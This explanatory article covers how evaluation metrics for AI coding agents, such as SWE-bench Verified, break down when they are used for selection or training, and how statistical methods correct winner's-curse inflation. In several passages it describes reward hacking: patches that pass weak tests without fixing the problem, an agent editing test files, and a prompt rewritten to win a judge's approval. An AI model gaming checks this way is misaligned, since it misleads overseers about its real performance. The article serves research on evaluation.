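# Why evaluation metrics fail when reused as optimisation targets for agents

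## What changes when a measurement becomes a target

An evaluation of an AI agent is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the agent's work on them. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a search engine. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used evaluation for agents that write software, contains 500 problem reports from open-source projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch, a set of changes intended to fix the problem. The patch is then passed or failed using unit tests, which are short programs that run the patched code and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. The agent's score is the share of problems on which its patch passes.

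Whoever runs the evaluation wants to know whether the patches really fix the problems, and the tests answer that only in part. Let V stand for the true goal, the quality that the designer wants, and U for the proxy score, the number that the tests actually produce. The measurement error X is the difference between them, whatever its cause:

U = V + X

The equation is true by definition. It is useful because it draws attention to how X behaves. How much X's behaviour matters depends on what people do with the score.

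A developer may report an agent's benchmark score to tell others how good the agent is. A developer may also use the score for selection, comparing several agents, or several attempts by one agent at the same task, and keeping whichever scored highest. Or a developer may train on the score, changing the agent so that its future work scores higher. One benchmark often serves all these purposes in turn. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how laboratories "hillclimb", improving a model step by step on a few chosen benchmarks, and then publish scores on the public ones. Outsiders cannot tell which benchmarks a laboratory used for training or selection and which it kept as a held-out set, meaning tasks used for neither.

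Reporting scores and selecting agents need to be considered separately because they are sensitive to different errors. Suppose a lenient test suite adds ten points to every agent's score. Every reported score is then ten points too high, but the ranking is unchanged. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant orders outputs exactly as the true reward does, so picking the top scorer does no harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified when it does not preserve the true objective's ordering. An error that averages out to zero leaves scores accurate on average but can still put the wrong candidate on top. A check of average accuracy therefore does not reveal gameability, the extent to which a score can rise through X while V stays the same.

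### How unit tests go wrong

The program, test suite or model that marks an output as right or wrong is the verifier, and it can make two mistakes. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. Say a report asks for a date function that handles leap years, and the tests try only 2024: a patch that hard-codes 29 February 2024 passes. A false negative is a right output that the verifier rejects, for instance a sound patch that fails because the tests demand an exact error message which the report never mentioned. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. (Youden's index, which a later section uses, combines the two rates in one number.)

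SWE-bench Verified has many tests that accept wrong solutions and many that reject correct ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of its problems and reran the patches of the top 30 agents. Of the patches that had passed, 19.78% now failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and it dropped to fifth place, so the weak tests had distorted the ranking of agents as well as their scores. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that its staff audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Because the audit covered only those problems, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the two figures imply that at least 16% of all its problems have this flaw.

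Making tests stricter is not a general solution, because stricter tests reject more correct patches as well as more wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses 82,579 candidate patches to measure how well coding agents' own tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. The strictest configuration caught 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

Errors also differ in what they depend on. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, a test that times out on a busy machine might fail one correct patch in fifty, regardless of which patch it is. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the output or on the task. If a test suite never runs the code on an empty file, every patch that crashes only on empty files will pass, however often the suite is rerun. Over hundreds of tasks, random errors shift the score by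 a steady, predictable amount. Systematic errors keep affecting the same kinds of output, and an agent can come to produce more of those outputs.

### How a score comes to act on an agent

The agent's policy is its current way of choosing outputs, defined as a probability distribution over everything it might write or do in response to a task. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the policy to produce rollouts, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely.

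A widespread algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which grades every rollout on a curve. For each task the policy produces a group of rollouts; DeepSeek-AI, the Chinese developer, used 16 per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each rollout then gets an advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the push it exerts on the model:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

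Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 8 of the 16 rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, its advantage is 3.87, and each of the others has −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong.

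A false positive does the most damage when it is the only pass in a group of attempts. On a task that the agent cannot yet solve, a group would normally give no training signal, but one wrong patch that passes trains the model strongly towards that patch. Such tasks are not rare. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) accompanies a release of 1,087 training tasks. Sampled attempts never solved 138 of them and always solved 379. A false positive is exploitable when it is systematic and the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A lucky pass from a flaky test also affects the model, but in no consistent direction.

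DeepSeek-AI had seen reward hacking, where an agent raises its reward without doing the task better, when it trained at scale against neural reward models (models that learn to predict a quality score). It therefore chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, such as running code against predefined test cases. These rewards do not depend on a learned model, but incorrect code can still pass the tests.

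A developer can also optimise for a score without training the model. In best-of-n selection, the model produces n rollouts for a task and the system returns the one with the highest score. The model is unchanged, but the outputs that reach the user are no longer typical of it. Developers can also revise the agent's standing instructions. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge model's approval rate for the agent's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

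Such methods can be compared by their optimisation pressure, meaning how far they move the outputs from the starting policy. This is commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 rollouts with natural logarithms. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning usually produces a much larger divergence, and GRPO as usually implemented includes a KL penalty to limit it. KL divergence is only a rough guide to the risk of exploiting the score, because a policy can change a lot in ways that the score measures accurately, or change only slightly and still reach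 an exploit.

### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's curse

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains why this happens, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms.

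Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores also selects for noise. A very high score probably combines real quality with a lucky error, so the quality falls short of the score. This is unavoidable when the metric is inexact. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship that held for ordinary cases breaks down. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between score and goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades without improving their knowledge. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. In the standard story, possibly a legend, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, giving people a reason to breed them.

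Measurement error fully accounts for the regressional variant, whose simplest model is again U = V + X, the goal plus normally distributed noise. It also accounts for the extremal variant, provided X can depend on the output, as the gauge's error depends on the wind. The causal and adversarial variants also end in a large X, but in those cases someone's action changes the relationship between score and goal, so earlier measurements of X become outdated. This distinction is less clear for agents. An agent that edits the test files is manipulating the metric, which is causal or adversarial Goodhart. But if the whole rollout counts as the output, a rollout containing the edit is another output with a large positive error, and selection works on it the same way as on any other.

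Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse, or winner's curse, is that the highest of several estimates is probably too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Yudkowsky argues that a search for high values of a metric U finds the places where U exceeds the true value V, whether the gap comes from noise in measuring U or from flaws in its definition. This can happen without any intent to cheat, simply by keeping whatever scores well, and a wider search finds more such places.

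Garrabrant's earlier essay *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives two toy cases, one mild and one severe. In the mild case, V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The winner's score overstates its quality by half the score on average, but choosing the highest U is still the best strategy without seeing V. In the severe case, U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U except at 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation between U and V is above 0.99, yet the highest score belongs to one of the two points where V is lowest. The highest-scoring option is therefore always expected to fall short of its score, but choosing it only sometimes does harm. Whether it does depends on the shape of the error's far tail, which a high correlation across ordinary outputs does not reveal.

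### An example with three outputs

Gans (2026) gives a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, in which a language model answers a prompt with one of three outputs. Each output has a true quality (the probability that it is acceptable) and a spurious feature that the reward also favours. The reward score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

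| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality (V) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy score (U) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Error (X) | −0.28 | −0.12 | +0.24 |

The score works well under the starting policy. Outputs 1 and 2 make up 98% of what the model writes, the score ranks them correctly, and its correlation with quality is 0.88. It understates the quality of both outputs, so if anything it appears too strict. However, output 3 gets the highest score even though it is the worst output.

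Training then raises the expected score, subject to a KL penalty of strength λ. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(U/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and more pressure to raise the score. Gans calculates the mean quality at the start and at the limit, and the rows in between follow from his formula.

| λ | KL divergence | Probability of output 3 | Mean score | Mean quality |
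|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting policy | 0 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| limit (λ → 0) | 3.91 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training moves probability from output 2 to output 1, and score and quality rise together. Once output 2 has all but vanished, the only way left to raise the score is to move from output 1 to output 3. That move adds the last 0.02 to the score but removes more than half of the quality. This stage, in which the proxy score still rises while performance on the true goal falls, is called overoptimisation. Lambert separates it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A held-out set catches overfitting but would not catch overoptimisation here,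 because the same formula would give the same rising score on fresh prompts. Only an oracle reward, a score from a trusted checker that plays no part in training, would show the fall in quality.

Best-of-n selection can also pick output 3, without any training. The highest-scoring of four draws has a mean quality of 0.844, compared with 0.743 for a single random draw. But output 3 is selected whenever it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it grows with n. From 19 draws onwards, keeping the top score is worse than picking at random, and with 100 draws the mean quality is 0.47. A designer who checked the score beforehand by reading 20 outputs of the starting policy would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing output 3.

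## How much the best score overstates the winner

Under simple assumptions, a developer can calculate the size of the winner's curse from the number of candidates, how much they really differ, and how noisy their scores are. The calculation applies to a single choice made with one selection set, the tasks whose scores decide which candidate the developer keeps. Reusing the same set over repeated rounds makes the bias larger.

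### Three options worth nothing

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the standard example. A decision maker compares three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are unbiased and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations.

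The disappointment grows with the number of options. Let c_K be the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The maximum is below a value v only if all K draws are, so if each draw is below v with probability F(v), the maximum is below v with probability F(v)^K. c_K is the mean of that distribution. Smith and Winkler's table stops at ten options, and the last two columns here extend it.

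| Options (K) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum (c_K) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Selection also makes confidence intervals unreliable. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains the true value 95% of the time for an option fixed in advance. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, explains that the interval loses this guarantee when the data are used to pick the option. With 16 equally good options, the winner's interval contains the true value only 67% of the time.

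The bias does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate that is truly best. Then, with U for score and V for true quality as before,

U_w − V_w ≥ U_w − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as w, and the right one because w scored at least as high as b. The last term is the error of one fixed candidate. If the scores are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the winner's error must average zero or more.

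Equal options are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and found that the disappointment shrinks as Δ increases. A fault in their simulation made the published figures too small, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than their article reported. Their 2007 correction replaces those figures, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old ones.

| Gap between true values (Δ) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
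|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment as first printed | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Disappointment, corrected | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Chance of choosing the best option | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

### Splitting the winner's lead into quality and luck

A developer comparing agents does not know the gaps between them, but may have a rough idea of how widely they vary. Suppose the agents' true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each score is the agent's true quality plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e, the standard error. We can then break down the winner's lead in four steps.

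1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance s² + e². The share that comes from real differences is the reliability, h² = s²/(s² + e²).
2. The highest of K scores exceeds the mean m by c_K × √(s² + e²) on average. This is the measured lead.
3. The best prediction of an agent's quality from its score is m + h²(U − m). The slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U, and since the error is independent of quality, the covariance is just s². The winner's true lead is therefore h² times its measured lead.
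4. The remainder, (1 − h²) times the measured lead, is the overstatement.

Suppose 16 agents have true pass rates around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. We assume for now that the tests mark every patch correctly, so the only error is luck in which tasks the selection set contains. The standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 points for a pass rate of 50% over 100 tasks.

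| | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (e) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Reliability (h²) | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Measured lead over the average | 10.3 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| True lead | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Overstatement | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

With 100 tasks, the winner scores about 60.3%, although its true score is 52.7%. With 1,000 tasks, the winner scores only 56.0% but is a better agent. A large lead on a small selection set is therefore weak evidence of a large improvement.

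Testing more agents helps less than it appears to. If the developer tries 100 agents instead of 16 on the same 100 tasks, the measured lead rises to 14.6 points and the true lead to 3.9. The true lead is still 26% of the measured lead, because reliability does not depend on the number of agents. Adding tasks raises that share.

If the developer retests the winner on 100 fresh tasks, its score will drop to about 52.7% on average, even though the agent has not changed. This is regression to the mean. An extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because the luck in the first does not carry over. Low scores regress too. An agent that scored 40% should score about 47.4% on average next time, so a developer who modifies the worst agents and retests them will see an improvement even if the modifications did nothing.

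### When the choice is right and the report is wrong

As in Garrabrant's mild case, choosing the top scorer is still the best policy here. Predicted quality rises steadily with the score, so no other agent has a higher expected quality, and the winner beats a randomly chosen agent by 2.7 points on average even with only 100 tasks. The mistake is to announce 60.3%. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) draws the same distinction: the decisions are sound, and the fault lies in the naive estimate of what they will yield. (If the errors are not normal, or depend on quality, the choice itself can be bad.)

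*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three easily confused quantities. The first is the gap between the winner's score and its own true quality, which is 7.6 points in the 100-task example. The second is the gap between the winner's score and the true quality of the best candidate. The best of the 16 agents leads the average by 1.77 × 3 = 5.3 points, so this gap is 5.0 points. The third is regret, the quality lost by failing to pick the best candidate, which is 2.6 points. Regret always equals the first gap minus the second. Correcting the winner's reported score does not change regret, because the same agent still goes into use. In the paper's simulations of two-way comparisons, picking the candidate with the higher raw average kept regret lowest, although that average was often a poor estimate of the winner's value.

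Averaging over many choices does not remove the overstatement either. Gelman considers a decision maker who chooses between two options in each of many situations and then estimates the value of the whole plan. Similarly, a developer might send each category of task to whichever of two agents scored higher on 50 trial tasks in that category. Suppose the agents are equally good in every category, with pass rates near 50%. Each trial score has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the winning scores are too high by 0.56 × 7.1, or 4.0 points, on average. Adding categories does not cancel this error, because the winning score is too high on average in every category. The combined system therefore appears 4 points better than either agent, although its true pass rate is the same.

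An overstated score can lead to a wrong decision when the developer compares the winner with something outside the contest. Berman and colleagues call one such case champion-challenger, where a firm has a well-tested default and wants to know whether the best newcomer beats it. If the current agent is known from long use to solve 54% of tasks, switching to the newcomer would make things worse, because its expected quality is 52.7% even though it scored 60.3%.

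### Shrinking each estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The developer starts with a prior, a distribution describing how good the candidates are likely to be before anyone tests them, and combines it with each score using Bayes' rule. In the normal model, this gives the prediction from step 3, with a separate reliability for each candidate:

adjusted estimate = m + h_i² × (U_i − m), where h_i² = s²/(s² + e_i²)

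Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean, and pulls noisier scores further. If the prior is right, the adjusted estimate of the winner is neither too high nor too low on average. It needs no further correction for having won, because it already uses all the scores, and the scores determine which candidate won.

If every agent takes the same number of tasks, every score shrinks towards the mean by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If some agents take fewer tasks, their scores are noisier and shrink more, which can change the ranking. Suppose agent A scored 56% on 1,000 tasks, while agent B, which costs far more to run, scored 59% on 100. With the same prior as before (mean 50, standard deviation 3), A's adjusted estimate is 50 + 0.78 × 6 = 54.7 and B's is 50 + 0.26 × 9 = 52.4. A is the better choice despite its lower score. B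 would have needed a score of almost 68% to match A's estimate. Ranking by raw scores favours the agents that the developer has tested least.

Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker may be unable to know the prior. He proposes setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option whose estimate could be off by the largest multiple of its stated uncertainty before the result fell below that minimum. If the developer needs at least 52%, A has a margin of 4 points, or 2.5 standard errors, and B has a margin of 7 points, or 1.4 standard errors, so A wins. If the developer needs at least 55%, the margins are 0.6 and 0.8 standard errors, so B wins. The method needs no prior, but the choice depends on the minimum, and the method doesn't estimate how good the winner is.

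A developer can also estimate the prior from the scores, a method called empirical Bayes. The variance of the observed scores should be about s² + e², so subtracting the known e² leaves an estimate of s². With few candidates this estimate is very rough. In the 16-agent example with 100 tasks, the observed variance averages 34, with a standard error of about 12. Subtracting the e² of 25 leaves an estimate of 9 give or take 12, which is compatible with no real differences between the agents. With 1,000 tasks the estimate is 9 give or take 4. A developer who has tested many agents before can use their scores to improve the estimate, provided that the new agents resemble the old ones.

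The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, studied how neighbourhoods are chosen using estimates of how well poor children who grow up there do as adults. A normal prior fitted the data imperfectly. In simulations based on those data, empirical Bayes intervals for the chosen neighbourhoods contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city area. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse there but did not remove it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), on online product experiments, also treats checking the prior as vital.

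### Corrections that need no prior

Andrews and colleagues offer a frequentist correction, meaning one whose guarantees hold whatever the true values are. Because a winning score must exceed the runner-up's, they treat it as drawn from a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true quality at which the observed score would be the median of that truncated curve. Repeating the calculation for other percentiles gives a confidence interval. Statisticians call this conditional inference because the guarantee holds separately for each possible winner.

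The correction depends heavily on how close the runner-up's score is to the winner's. Suppose the best of 16 agents scores 60%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The table shows the correction for a distant runner-up and for a close one.

| Estimate and 95% interval for the winner | Runner-up at 50% | Runner-up at 58% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.0 (50 to 70) | 60.0 (50 to 70) |
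| Conditional | 59.8 (48 to 70) | 52.7 (13 to 69) |
| Hybrid | 59.8 (48 to 70) | 52.7 (42 to 69) |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. After a near-tie, the conditional interval becomes too wide to be useful, because a score just above the cut-off for winning is compatible with a very wide range of low true values. The hybrid method, which Andrews and colleagues recommend by default, limits the width by also requiring the true value to lie within a wide interval that is valid for all the candidates at once, but its guarantee holds only on average over all the agents that might have won. Berman and colleagues found hybrid intervals wider than necessary in their simulations.

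Andrews and colleagues tested their method on JOBSTART, a 1980s trial that offered training to American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The Department of Labor then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where estimated earnings fell by $1,135 on average. In simulations based on the trial, the usual estimate for the best site was too high between 85% and 90% of the time. But correcting the actual San Jose estimate for the winner's curse changed it by at most $3, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. The disappointing replication must have had other causes, such as San Jose's close links with local employers. When a winner later does badly, its original lead over the runner-up helps to show whether the winner's curse is the reason.

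A simpler approach is to choose the winner on one half of the tasks and report its score on the other, held-out half. That score is unbiased without any assumption about a prior or a normal distribution. But the choice is worse because it uses less data. With 50 of the 100 tasks used for selection, the winner's true lead falls from 2.7 points to 2.1, and its reported score has a standard error of 7.1. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss in their JOBSTART simulations, where splitting the data cut the average benefit of the chosen site by over a quarter. Cross-fitting recovers some precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitting estimated the winner's own value best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart.

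Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied two remedies in 2007. One, the parametric bootstrap, treats the measured scores as if they were the true qualities. It simulates new scores around them, repeats the selection many times and subtracts the average overstatement. But measured scores are more spread out than true qualities, so the best agent is easier to identify in the simulations than in reality, and the bootstrap subtracts too little. In the 16-agent example, it would subtract about 5.7 points on average, when the real overstatement is 7.6.

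A newer method, from *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), picks the winner by a weighted lottery that strongly favours high scores. Because every candidate's chance of being picked is known, the method can correct for the selection exactly. In one of the paper's simulations, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones. However, the lottery occasionally picks a candidate other than the top scorer, and a developer must decide to use it before choosing. For public leaderboards, where readers care about the whole ranking, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes publishing adjusted scores with the probability that each model holds each rank, and grouping models into tiers when the data cannot separate them.

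### Errors that candidates share

All the figures for the 16 agents assume that their errors are independent. When agents take the same tasks, their errors are partly shared, because a selection set with unusually many easy tasks raises all their scores together. Smith and Winkler show how this matters with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. Choosing the higher estimate creates a bias if the errors are independent, since at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, but creates no bias if the errors are identical.

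Suppose half the error variance in the 100-task example is shared by all the agents. Only the other half can affect which agent wins. The winner's measured lead is then 8.2 points, of which 3.4 are real. A developer who ignored the shared error and applied the old reliability of 0.26 would estimate the real lead at only 2.2 points. Calculating the noise from the differences between agents on the same tasks, instead of from each agent's score alone, avoids this mistake.

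Errors in the tests are harder to correct. Weak tests can inflate some agents' scores more than others', as Yu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose this inflation varies between the 16 agents with a standard deviation of 3 points, as much as their real quality does, and independently of it. Even with unlimited tasks, only half of the winner's 7.5-point lead would be real. The standard error would be zero, so shrinkage based on it would not change the score, and Andrews and colleagues' interval would narrow around the wrong value. Splitting the tasks would not help, because both halves would be scored with the same kind of flawed test. To measure this part of the error, the developer has to compare a sample of the scores with results from a more reliable checker.

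## What happens when one evaluation set is reused round after round

Many agents now improve through a loop. A model proposes a change to the agent's prompt, tools or code, a program scores the changed agent on a set of tasks, and the loop keeps the change if the score went up. The next proposal starts from the latest kept version, and the program scores it on the same tasks. The winner's curse applies in every round, but the calculation for a single choice no longer does, because each new candidate depends on how earlier ones scored on those tasks.

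The incumbent is the version the loop currently keeps, and a commit replaces it with a candidate. A version's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out tasks.

### How repeated scores leak information about the tasks

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 52.3% by luck. The contestant can score higher by submitting the majority vote, on each label, of the roughly 200 sets that scored above 50%. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages, so the vote scores about 57%. On new labels it is still right only half the time. With k submissions and n labels, the excess over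 50% grows as √(log k / n) from picking the best set, but as √(k/n) from voting. A loop that merges many edits, each of which raised the score by luck, inflates its score in a similar way.

Reusing an evaluation set even once can inflate a score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 meaningless variables and random labels. The analyst used a holdout set of 10,000 examples to check which variables correlated with the label, built a classifier from 500 that passed, and tested it on the same holdout set. The classifier scored over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

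Both papers propose to limit what the holdout set reveals. In Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst submits a candidate and the program compares its average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the program returns the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst can then ask a huge number of questions as long as few of the candidates overfit. In the simulation this prevented the false 63%. However, the formal guarantee needs far more data than agent evaluations have. To answer 100 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. (The simulation used looser settings than the proof allows.)

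Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. One version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. With k submissions and n labels, the leaderboard's error then grows no faster than the cube root of (log k)/n, because each lucky high score raises the score the next submission must beat. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

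Blum and Hardt add that analysts who check a holdout set only to see whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder, which may be why reuse sometimes does little harm. A keep-if-better loop is similar, but it accepts any improvement, however small. The protection weakens if the proposer also sees individual results from the selection set, or if several loops share the set and exchange what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

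### Inflation in prompts that a model rewrites for itself

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the inflation directly. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four rewrites (K = 4). Under the greedy rule, the loop adopted the highest-scoring rewrite if it beat the current instruction on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout the run. Another 600 items, not used in the loop, gave the held-out accuracy. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

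The main study was pre-registered and had eight runs in each arm. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the evaluation without giving the proposer more information. The table gives the results under the greedy rule, in percentage points.

| | Final inflation: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
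| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The larger set also produced better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

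In a separate group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Such a loop therefore depends on its evaluation to reject most of the rewrites it generates. In the pre-registered runs, 19 of the 69 greedy commits made with 16 items lowered held-out accuracy. With 256 items the share was no smaller (49 of 150), but most of those losses were under 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement.

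### An error that all the candidates share

Hu and Tang's model of one generation splits each candidate's measured gain over the incumbent into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + c + η

The candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each candidate has its own error η, but they all share the error c because each is compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those items, all four candidates look better than they are.

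As with agents that take the same tasks, the shared error c cannot change which candidate ranks first. The one-shot formula therefore gives the expected amount by which the top rewrite's score overstates its performance on fresh items, provided that the reliability counts only η as noise. But c affects whether the top candidate beats the incumbent, and committing rewrites only when they appear better adds a further bias. A single rewrite that is truly one standard error worse than the incumbent has a 16% chance of looking better. When it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the loop records a gain of about half a standard error when performance has fallen by one.

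If most proposed rewrites are harmful, a positive measured gain isn't enough reason to accept one. With independent errors, the best threshold for a single decision is −μe²/s², where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects and e is the standard error of the measured gain. In a pilot with the 1.5B model on TREC, rewrites after the first generation had a mean effect of −9.4 points and a standard deviation of 7.1. With these values, if two versions get different results on a tenth of the items, the threshold is about 12 points with 16 items and under 1 point with 256. On 16 items each answer is worth 6.25 points, so a rewrite should be accepted only if it gets at least two more answers right than the version it would replace.

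The fresh-item model was accurate on average for first-generation commits, which were made before any selection had used the items. With 16 items it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points and Hu and Tang observed 9.1, although single settings were off by several points. For commits against an incumbent that had already won on the same items, the model gives an overstatement of 9.7 points, but the observed value was 5.2.

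Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. Suppose the incumbent passes 12 of 16 items, or 75%, although its true rate is 60%. A rewrite with a true rate of 69% and ordinary luck passes 11, so the loop rejects it. The incumbent's past luck acts as a hidden threshold for any rewrite that isn't similar enough to share that luck. Lock-in would explain why inflation does not accumulate at a constant rate. With 16 items, inflation averaged 7.6 points in generations 1 to 3, 11.8 in generations 4 to 10 and 13.6 in the last ten.

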